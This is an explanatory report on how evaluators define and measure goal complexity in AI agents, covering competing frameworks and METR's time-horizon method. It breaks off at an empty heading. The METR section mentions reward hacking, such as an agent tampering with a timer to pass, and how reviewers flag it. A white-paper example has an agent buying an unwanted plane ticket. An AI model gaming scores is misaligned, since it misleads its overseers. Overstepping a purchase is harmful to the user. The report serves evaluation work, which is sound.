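# Goal complexity in AI agents: how evaluators measure long, varied and novel goals

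## What is goal complexity, and why measure it?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with little supervision. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to software that lets it search the web, run code, send messages, change records or act in other ways. Goal complexity, one of the dimensions on which researchers compare agents, is roughly the difficulty and variety of the goals an agent can achieve and the conditions under which it can achieve them.

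Goal complexity is easy to grasp but hard to define. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) observe that turning off a light switch is easier than finding a life partner or choosing the right interest rate for a national economy. Choosing the interest rate is hard because the decision takes many steps, its aims conflict, it affects millions of people, and circumstances change while the central bank deliberates. An agent might handle some of these difficulties but not others.

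The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts two companies' definitions: OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Singapore's government published a framework for governing agents in January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reports that the framework acknowledges the lack of consensus and instead lists common features: agents plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. These features define an agent well enough for measurement.

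### From instruction to result

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a test in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The agent starts with the customer's message and a set of tools, which are functions it can call to fetch information or change something outside itself. It can use these tools to look up the company's policy, verify the customer's identity, pay out a refund and send a confirmation.

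A language model on its own only produces text, so a surrounding program, called a scaffold or agent harness, carries out its requests. When the model writes a request for the identity check, the scaffold runs the check and adds the result to the model's input. It then runs the model again to get the next request, and repeats this until the model writes a closing reply to the customer. The scaffold also gives the model its tools and memory.

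To pass the grading in the sketch, the agent must leave the company's records showing the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed, keep the refund to 100 or less, and finish the conversation within ten turns. A language model also rates whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. An agent fails if it tells the customer the money is on its way but hasn't processed the refund. Anthropic makes the same point about booking a flight, where the agent succeeds only if the reservation is in the airline's database, whatever it told the passenger.

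A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks like this one, with a scoring rule, that evaluators use to compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known example, consists of real problem reports from popular Python projects. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others. The score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the scaffold's effect can be large. In separate engineering notes on long coding jobs, Anthropic describes a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator. It produced complete applications over sessions of several hours, where simpler designs fell short.

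### Three ways to divide up agency

Much of the later literature builds on a white paper that OpenAI published in 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, see no clear line between agents and other AI systems. They speak instead of "agenticness", a matter of degree: a system has more of it the more complex the goals it can reach and the surroundings it can reach them in, the better it adapts, and the less direct supervision it needs. They split it into four components:

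- Goal complexity: how challenging would a person find the goal, and how wide a range of goals can the system achieve? A system that correctly answers analytical questions across programming and law has more of it than a classifier that can only sort texts into those two subjects.
- Environmental complexity: how complex are the surroundings in which the system can succeed? A program that plays every board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess.
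- Adaptability: how well does the system react to novel or unexpected circumstances? Human customer-service staff can deal with a request that nobody foresaw, and an automated service that follows fixed rules cannot.
- Independent execution: how far can the system reliably reach its goals with little human intervention? A car that drives itself under certain circumstances has more of it than a car that needs a driver throughout.

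*Validity Is What You Need* (2025) objects that this notion of agency is watered down compared with the one in other scientific literature. The notion is modest, and Shavit and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from consciousness and self-motivation. That helps evaluators, because each component concerns something a test could in principle observe.

The contents of the environmental component matter more for measurement. Shavit and colleagues include four things in it that many people would expect under goals: using several external tools, working across subject domains, having several stakeholders (people or organisations with an interest in the outcome), and long time horizons. Goal complexity still covers difficulty for a human, the range of goals, and any targets for reliability, speed and safety.

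Goal complexity and environmental complexity are hard to separate in practice. Their own example of goal complexity is a system that works across programming and law, although they list crossing domains as an environmental property, and the board-game program could equally illustrate a wide range of goals. Later papers that use the scheme differ on whether to separate the two. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, define goal complexity as carrying out a wide range of distinct tasks and leave stakeholders and tools under the environment. *Validity Is What You Need* combines the two and attributes both to the rich internal representations that language models acquire in training.

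Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a different scheme with four dimensions: autonomy (how far a system can act without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity, and generality (the range of roles and tasks it can handle). They define goal complexity mostly by a goal's structure: whether it breaks down into subgoals, how many steps the plan needs, how many aims compete, and what must not happen along the way. They grade it on a scale from no goal to unbounded complexity. Unlike the OpenAI scheme, theirs counts the length of the plan as part of goal complexity and puts breadth under generality.

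To help anticipate harm, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. None of them is called goal complexity. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if built to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon. In the paper's example, a user doing a literature review with a search engine types queries, reads papers, follows up bibliographies and writes the text, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic.

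Underspecification in this sense means that a goal leaves open the method for achieving it. A goal can also leave open what would count as success, which is a different and often worse problem.

Applied to the refund task, the schemes file the same facts in different places.

| Feature of the refund task | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs several tools | Environmental complexity | Efficacy, mainly | No separate place |
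| It must satisfy the customer within company policy | Environmental complexity | Goal complexity | No separate place |
| Later steps depend on earlier ones | No separate place, unless the task runs long | Goal complexity | Long-term planning |
| The same agent also handles cancellations | Goal complexity | Generality | No separate place |
| The customer asks for something unforeseen | Adaptability | Goal complexity, in part | No separate place |
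| Money moves without a clerk's approval | Independent execution | Autonomy and efficacy | Directness of impact |

The last column has gaps because that scheme is meant for assessing harm, and someone worried about harm has less need to know how well a system handles hard goals. This difference in purpose also means that translating between the schemes loses information. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) pairs independent execution with directness of impact, which is a fair match. It also pairs goal complexity with underspecification and goal-directedness, but that match is loose, because a system can pursue a quantifiable objective even when its goal is very simple, as a thermostat does.

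The rest of this report uses "goal complexity" broadly, to mean how hard and varied an agent's achievable goals are and the conditions under which it achieves them. Those conditions are how long the task runs, how many tools and subjects it involves, who has a stake in it, how unfamiliar it is, how reliably the agent succeeds and how much help it gets. This definition includes what the OpenAI scheme assigns to the environment and much of its other components. It is broad because evaluators only see agents pursue goals in a particular environment with particular tools. If an agent fails to process a refund, for example, it is hard to tell from that failure alone whether the goal was too difficult or the environment too hard to work in.

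There are good reasons to define goal complexity more narrowly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of agents' tools, separates it from "action space", the set of actions an agent can take. Under this definition, goal complexity depends on how much text the model can take in at once, a memory that extends beyond that limit, and the model's skill at choosing suitable steps, but not on its tools. Separating the ability to plan from the means to act helps evaluators consider what would happen if a developer gave an existing system more tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel at least partly disagree. They argue that access to outside knowledge can itself raise goal complexity, because the agent is no longer limited to what the model learned in training. However, the broader definition combines abilities that can vary independently, so a single overall score would mean little and each ability needs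 its own measurement.

### Capable models, simple goals

On the broad reading, goal complexity is a property of a system in a particular setup. A language model that can write a working program of several thousand lines could be used as the text classifier from the OpenAI white paper, which receives one document at a time and returns one word, "law" or "programming". It has no tools, no memory of the previous document and no second step, so its goal complexity is close to the minimum however capable the model is. With a code editor, a way to run tests and a scaffold that carries notes from one session to the next, the same model can achieve far more goals.

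Even a system with superhuman skill can have low goal complexity. AlphaGo reached a superhuman level at the board game Go, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate its goal complexity as low because its only goal is to win. They rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from several generations ago, much higher when it has tools, because it could coordinate work across several objectives.

### What the measurement is for

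The most obvious use of measuring goal complexity is deciding what work to delegate to an agent. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI personal assistant for help with baking a good chocolate cake that night. The system works out the ingredients, finds sellers, and has everything delivered along with a printed recipe. Delegating this makes sense only if the system can complete every step, and small failure rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 independent steps without error only about 37% of the time.

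Developers can test the steps of a task separately. Shavit and colleagues cite a team that was building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud services and wrote separate evaluations for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. But passing each evaluation does not show that the agent will combine these steps reliably. Shavit and colleagues conclude that there are few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions close to actual use. If that is right, evaluators have to measure performance on complex goals directly, because they cannot safely infer it from performance on simple ones.

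The same knowledge helps with oversight. In another hypothetical case from the white paper, a user outside Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. Requiring the user to approve purchases would have prevented this. But a user who has to approve many decisions gives each one less thought, so it helps to know which goals an agent reaches dependably. Checking the results also gets harder as goals become more complex. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a person can assess a summarising agent by comparing its summaries with human ones, but that a long plan with many trade-offs may be difficult for any human to evaluate directly.

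Flehmig and colleagues instead blame unpredictable environments for making agents unreliable in operation. They argue that goal complexity does not in itself cause this unreliability, because developers establish before release whether the system can handle the variety of tasks. The argument assumes flawless testing before release, which they acknowledge is impossible for complex agents. It also relies on a narrow definition of goal complexity that excludes the conditions of success. Including those conditions resolves most of the disagreement.

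Judgements of risk depend on the setup too. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, for instance by deploying malicious code, while an agent can hack a website itself. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, add that the same model may summarise articles in one setting and support clinical decisions in another, so a single risk category for the model will be wrong in some settings. Goal complexity is only one part of judging risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo self-driving car the same goal complexity as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but they rate the car higher on efficacy because it acts directly on the physical world, where mistakes are hard to reverse.

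Developers publish little safety information about whole agents. *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports on a survey of 30 agents by Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge and colleagues. The survey found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Staufer says this matters because safety-critical behaviour arises not just from the underlying model but also from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, which very few developers share evaluations of.

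## Can the complexity of a goal be put on one scale?

A single scale of goal complexity would let evaluators rank any two goals, and then rank agents by the hardest goals they reach. Researchers in several fields have proposed candidates. Four goals make useful test cases, because they are demanding for different reasons:

- Winning a game of Go against a strong player.
- Filling in 1,000 identical forms, one for each customer on a list.
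- Proving a theorem with a one-line statement. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2.
- Finding a suitable life partner.

Most people would call the forms tedious rather than complex, but they would disagree about how to order the other three. A good scale should put the forms at the bottom and order the rest on some stated basis.

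### Six levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare pursuing a goal to getting through a maze. The maze is harder if the route is longer, each junction offers more choices, several things have to happen in parallel, or the whole maze is bigger. Their scale has six levels, and they place four systems on it.

| Level | What the agent can do | Systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0, no goal | Pursues nothing, so it is not an agent | |
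| GC.1, minimal | Pursue a single goal fairly directly | |
| GC.2, low | Pursue a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | AlphaGo |
| GC.3, intermediate | Break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| GC.4, high | Balance and order many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, Waymo car |
| GC.5, unbounded | All of the above, and also generate its own goals and interpret underspecified ones | |

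The definitions are easy to follow, but two raters might not apply them in the same way. Filling in the forms is a single goal that an agent can pursue directly, which fits GC.1, but it also breaks into 1,000 subgoals that the agent can each pursue directly, which fits GC.3. Winning at Go is one goal, but a strong player has to balance territory against the safety of several groups of stones, which sounds more like GC.4.

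The rating of ChatGPT-3.5 has a similar problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it at GC.3 because it responds sensibly to a range of complicated requests. But GC.3 is defined by the ability to split goals into subtasks, and they say ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning to do this once a goal is complex enough. The ratings are their own judgements, each with a short justification. Independent raters would probably agree that a Waymo car belongs above a thermostat, but there is less reason to expect them to agree about neighbouring levels.

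The levels also leave out skill. A Go program that loses to beginners still pursues a single goal through a long sequence of moves, so it would get GC.2, the same as AlphaGo.

### Counting steps

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using plan length as a more concrete proxy, by counting the steps an agent needs to reach the goal and comparing them with what people typically need. But a step is hard to define. Filling in a form might be one step to an office manager, 20 to the clerk who does it and several hundred to a program that controls a keyboard. Planning researchers often arrange a goal in layers, with broad aims at the top and executable actions at the bottom, so the same goal has a different length at each layer.

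If an evaluator fixed the unit, for instance by counting each use of a tool, the count would depend more on the agent's method than on the goal. An agent that writes a short script to fill in many forms would need a handful of steps, while an agent that types them in one by one would need thousands.

Even with a fixed unit, counting steps ranks the goals in the wrong order. Filling in 1,000 forms with 20 boxes each takes 20,000 entries, whereas a game of Go usually ends within about 300 moves. Go is hard because of the choice at each move, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the possible variations outnumber the atoms in the universe. A finished proof of a theorem contains only the steps that worked. The published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a little over 100 pages long, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to find it.

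### Description length, entropy and computational complexity

Several mathematical definitions of complexity don't depend on what someone counts as a step, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention three of them as possible ways to measure goals.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Applied to goals, it becomes the length of the shortest complete description of the goal and the conditions for achieving it. This measure works well for repetitive goals, since "fill in this form for every customer on the list" is barely longer than the instruction for one customer. But it underrates hard goals with short descriptions. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line and the rules of Go fit on a page, so proving the theorem and winning at Go would both count as simple.

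Measuring the solution instead of the goal doesn't help. A very short program can find a proof of any provable theorem by generating every possible proof in order of length and checking each one. The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time. Also, no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every input, and compression software gives only an upper limit.

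Shannon entropy measures unpredictability. If the possible goals have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A household system that might have to switch off any one of 1,024 lamps, all equally likely, has an entropy of 10 bits. A system that always has to win at Go has an entropy of zero, because its goal never varies. Entropy partly reflects the variety of goals, but not their difficulty. It also requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, which nobody has for something like finding a partner.

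Computational complexity theory comes closer to measuring difficulty. It studies how the time or memory needed to solve a type of problem grows with the size of the problem. Problems in the class P can be solved in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. For problems in the larger class NP, a computer can at least check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take much longer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link GC.1 to P, both GC.3 and GC.4 to NP, and GC.5 to problems beyond the usual classes, such as those that no algorithm can solve.

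These complexity classes describe families of problems with no limit on their size, but a goal is usually a single problem. Go on the standard board has a finite number of positions, so in principle a table could list the best move for each, which makes the game trivial in complexity theory. If the board can be any size, Go under Japanese rules is at least as hard as every problem in NP. That would rank it at least as high as the goals at GC.4, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo at GC.2. Some goals, such as finding a life partner, have no formal statement, so they can't be placed in any class.

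### Task complexity in the study of human work

Organisational psychologists have looked for the sources of complexity in the structure of the work itself. Wood, in *Task complexity* (1986), describes any task by its products, the acts required to make them, and the information cues that a person uses along the way. He derives three kinds of complexity from these and proposes indexes for calculating them:

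- Component complexity is the number of distinct acts and distinct cues.
- Coordinative complexity concerns the relations among acts, cues and products, for example whether the acts have to happen in a particular order.
- Dynamic complexity comes from changes in those relations while the work goes on.

Component complexity counts distinct acts. The thousandth form involves no act that the first one didn't, so component complexity hardly grows with the number of forms.

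Two years later, in 1988, Campbell identified four attributes of complex tasks. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, list them as the number of potential ways to reach an outcome, the number of desired outcomes, the number of conflicting outcomes, and the clarity of the connections. A rough application of both schemes to the four goals looks like this:

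| | Go | 1,000 forms | Theorem | Life partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component complexity | Few acts, many cues | Low | Unknown until someone finds a proof | High |
| Coordinative complexity | High | Almost none | High | High |
| Dynamic complexity | High, because of the opponent | None | None | High |
| Possible routes | Very many | Few | Many, mostly dead ends | Very many |
| Conflicting outcomes | None | None | None | Several |
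| Unclear link between action and result | Often | No | Often | Nearly always |

The forms come last, as they should, and the table shows why the other goals are hard. But turning it into a ranking would require weights. Whether the theorem is more complex than the game of Go depends on how much weight a moving opponent gets relative to an unknown list of steps, and neither scheme specifies this.

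Wood's method also requires detailed information about a task, down to the precise number of actions, according to *The Task Space*, a study of how teams perform on different tasks. An evaluator can supply these details for an assembly job but not for proving a theorem that no one has yet proved.

Chen and colleagues report that by 2012 a review had found 24 distinct definitions of task complexity. They measure complexity by counting the elements a person has to hold in mind at once. Learning the symbols of the chemical elements is difficult but not complex, because a student can learn each symbol separately. Solving 3x = 9 involves fewer symbols, but a beginner has to process 15 elements together to understand the solution. Someone who knows algebra retrieves the method from memory and has far fewer elements to hold in mind.

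On this view, a task's complexity depends on the person doing it. This makes it harder to put goals on one scale, and the same problem applies to AI. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem is a very different task for a language model trained on the published proof than it was for a mathematician in 1980, even though the goal is worded identically.

### Human working time

Time is a much simpler measure. Evaluators ask how long a skilled person needs for each task, which puts every task on the same scale without a theory of what makes it hard. The main example is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a set of measurements from a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It rates each agent by its time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a given rate. The hours indicate how difficult the task is, not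 how long the AI runs.

METR counts work as one task only if it is a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is therefore "a 1-hour task done 1000 times". Likewise, the pile of forms is a three-minute task, although completing them all would take a clerk 50 hours. Searching for needles in a ten-million-word haystack doesn't count as a long task either, because many people could each search part of the text. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand.

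Under this rule, the length of a task depends partly on whether its steps need each other's results. A thousand mathematicians could finish the 1,000 problems in an hour, but a thousand programmers couldn't do the same with a 1,000-hour debugging job, because most of them would be waiting for results from earlier steps. The relevant length is closer to that of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before.

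Dependence also affects how much damage a mistake does. Small error rates compound over 1,000 forms as they do over the steps of a single task, so even a careful agent is unlikely to get every form right. But each mistake affects only one form, and a clerk can correct it without changing the others. In debugging, an early wrong conclusion can mislead the agent for hours. Debugging also tests whether the agent can carry forward what it has learned, which the forms do not.

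The boundary is not always clear. If the forms were the accounts of 1,000 branches of one company and the totals had to agree, the pieces would partly depend on each other, and evaluators would have to decide whether the split was still trivial.

Time is less informative about the other test cases. A beginner and a champion can both finish a game of Go in an hour or two, but that time excludes the champion's years of training. Finding a partner can take years, though very little of that time is spent searching. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but that figure excludes the time other mathematicians spent on failed attempts and on the earlier results he used.

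### Profiles instead of a single number

Another option is to keep the different demands separate. *The Task Space* does this for research on teams, describing 102 tasks on 24 dimensions. Earlier typologies put each task into a single category, and the groupings varied. Crosswords and algebra problems are both "intellective" tasks in one typology but belong to different types in another. In an experiment with 1,231 people and 20 of the tasks, groups did anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual working alone. The 24 dimensions predicted results on unseen tasks significantly better than the traditional types did.

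*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It scores each test question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or on the internet) and volume. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so human working time is one of the 18 demands. The paper separately scores how hard the answer is to guess.

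Zhou and colleagues treat volume in a way that fits METR's rule. If a test asks for ten simple additions and gives credit only when all ten are right, the volume goes up but the demand for quantitative reasoning stays the same. They call this amalgamation and warn that it makes models look less able than they are, because one mistake fails the whole test.

Each scale has a written guide that describes every level and gives three example questions for each. Five people used the guides to rate a sample of questions, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, gave ratings close to the five people's consensus and then scored 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The levels from GC.0 to GC.5 would need a similar test before anyone could rely on them.

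Fifteen language models then answered the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues look at how its success rate falls as questions demand more on that scale, using only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. The ability score is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, scores 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. The scores also help to explain failures. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low.

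To test whether the profiles predict anything, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to forecast each model's success from a question's demand scores. They report how often the program gives a higher rating to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For questions from familiar tasks, the program averaged 0.84, the same as a language model trained on the text of the questions, which needs much more computation. The program scored 0.81 on tasks left out of training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out, while the language model scored 0.79 and 0.69. A third method, which used numerical summaries of the wording, fell to 0.48 on the unfamiliar benchmarks. The demand scores seem to capture something more general than the style of a particular test.

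Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version later published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in forecasting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The 2025 preprint reports ranking scores of 0.88 and 0.87 for the two models on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. The 88% may therefore be a ranking score rather than the share of forecasts that were correct.

These results are encouraging, but they come from written questions, and only a modest number of the benchmarks resemble an agent's work. The profiles don't measure conflicting aims, circumstances that change during the task, or how far each step depends on the last. These features, which Wood and Campbell considered central, account for much of what makes finding a partner hard. Prediction was also weaker for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, it fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new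 benchmarks.

A useful profile may not need all 18 numbers, since Zhou and colleagues found that six well-chosen scales predicted success almost as well. Volume also correlated strongly with many of the other demands. This may explain why working time can be a fair summary when the tasks are similar, since the ones that take longer tend to be harder in other ways too.

When tasks can be high in one demand and low in another, a single figure doesn't show which demand caused a failure. *ADeLe* notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test labelled "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the tests demand different things. A single figure can also make correct predictions impossible. Suppose agent A has an ability of 5 in logic and 1 in understanding other people, agent B has 3 in both, and an agent succeeds only when its abilities meet every demand of a task. Only A can prove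 a theorem that demands 4 in logic and no social understanding, and only B can settle a quarrel between flatmates that demands 2 in logic and 3 in understanding people. If each agent had a single score and succeeded whenever that score was at least as high as the task's difficulty, A's score would have to be higher than B's to explain the theorem and lower than B's to explain the quarrel, however the demands were weighted.

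## How is the length of task an agent can finish measured?

METR measures time horizons on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, a fairly narrow range of work. It uses hours instead of test scores because agents quickly outgrow tests. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that a new benchmark soon saturates, meaning the best systems score too high for it to distinguish them. Scores on its harder replacement cannot be compared with the old ones. No single test covered both GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025 that could write complex programs.

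*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by combining tasks from several collections and rating each task by how long skilled people take to complete it. METR still uses this method, with longer tasks and some changes to the details.

### Choosing the tasks and timing people

The original suite had 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections:

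- HCAST supplied 97 varied software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied seven difficult research problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours.
- SWAA, short for "software atomic actions", supplied 66 single steps that take between one and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote these because models from before 2023 failed at almost anything longer.

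One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the agent uses example files to work out the rules for converting one data format into another, then writes a program that applies them. In an eight-hour task, the agent must make a program that tests trading strategies on past data run 30 times as fast, without losing any of its functions.

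Each task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result, so nobody has to answer questions during the task or judge the work afterwards. This makes it easy to run the tasks many times and compare results fairly, but it excludes a lot of ordinary work.

METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks. It asks them to finish as quickly as they can and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the original paper, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks, but only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

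A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts only. The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task's length is four hours, whereas the ordinary average would be five. The geometric mean is an average on a logarithmic scale, where going from two hours to four is as big a step as going from four to eight. It suits the later calculation, which uses the same scale, and it gives less weight to one very slow person.

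RE-Bench problems have no natural finishing point. People worked on them for about eight hours and reached different scores. Kwa and colleagues therefore rated every RE-Bench problem at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. They had no usable human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so they estimated the length of those tasks themselves.

### Running the agents

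METR first combines a new model with a scaffold and tries it on a small set of development tasks. Staff use these tasks to choose a scaffold that suits the model and to fix failures unrelated to its ability, such as a tool that returns output in a format the model can't handle. METR then runs the model on a separate, larger set of tasks, so the tuning can't be tailored to the tasks used to measure the model.

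METR now runs each agent six times on every task, whereas Kwa and colleagues aimed for eight. Each run starts afresh and continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but they take at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks down and some tasks turn out to need repair.

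METR also checks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task. In the trading example, an agent might tamper with the timer instead of making the program faster. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and staff look for others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs before anyone changes a score. Staff also check that the agent didn't fail merely because its token limit was too low.

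METR then classifies every run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only these two outcomes. For HCAST tasks with a graded score, an agent succeeds if it reaches the same target METR set for the human professionals.

Some tasks are close variants of each other, and an agent that can do one can probably do the rest. Kwa and colleagues therefore gave each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

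### Fitting the curve

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. To summarise this decline, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. If t is the time a person needs for the task, the predicted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)))

Here h₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. METR fits both separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely. Kwa and colleagues borrowed the idea from the theory of human testing, where a person's ability is the difficulty at which they get half the questions right. In that theory, a question's difficulty usually comes from the test-takers' own results, but METR bases it on how long the task takes humans, so the time horizon is in minutes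 or hours.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and b is 0.7. For a one-hour task, log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 is 2, because one hour has to double twice to reach four. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.4, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)) is about 0.80. The same calculation for other lengths gives these results:

| Time a person needs | Doublings below the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 94% |
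| 1 hour | 2 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1 | 33% |
| 16 hours | −2 | 20% |

The agent's 80% horizon is therefore about one hour. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives the exact value, because b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t) must then equal the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, which is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 3.95 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 61 minutes.

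The ratio between the two horizons depends only on b. If b were 1.4, the same agent would have an 80% horizon of about two hours, because its success rate would stay high for longer and then drop more sharply. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of actual models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to b between about 0.54 and 0.69. The curve in the original example is therefore close to the steepest they observed.

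People often ask for a horizon at a much higher success rate, since few employers would accept work that fails one time in five. In the example, the 99% horizon would be only two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish such figures because it would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. A handful of faulty tasks could also change the result a great deal, since an agent might fail 1% of short tasks only because those tasks are broken.

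The logistic curve fits the results fairly well but not perfectly. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between tasks of under a minute and longer tasks, which come from different collections. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks.

### The first results, from 2019 to early 2025

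Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons for models from GPT-2 onwards. GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes and completed several tasks that take people more than four hours.

To find the rate of growth, they plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, in this case every 207 days, or about seven months. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the tasks and runs to estimate how much chance could have affected the result, and got a range of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon was much shorter but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

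Kwa and colleagues trust this rate of growth more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people an hour vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. If the suite includes easy ones, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays about the same. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this view. It varied the treatment of the human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons changed considerably more.

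The paper also offers some evidence about why horizons grew, by comparing 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by o1, an OpenAI model from a year later. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets of failures are not fully comparable, because o1 succeeded at more tasks and so its failures came from harder ones. Still, the comparison suggests that part of the growth came from agents noticing their mistakes and trying something else, which matters more the longer a task is.

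There were already signs of faster progress. o3's time horizon was clearly above the long-run trend line, and Kwa and colleagues thought the trend might have sped up in 2024.

### Time Horizon 1.1

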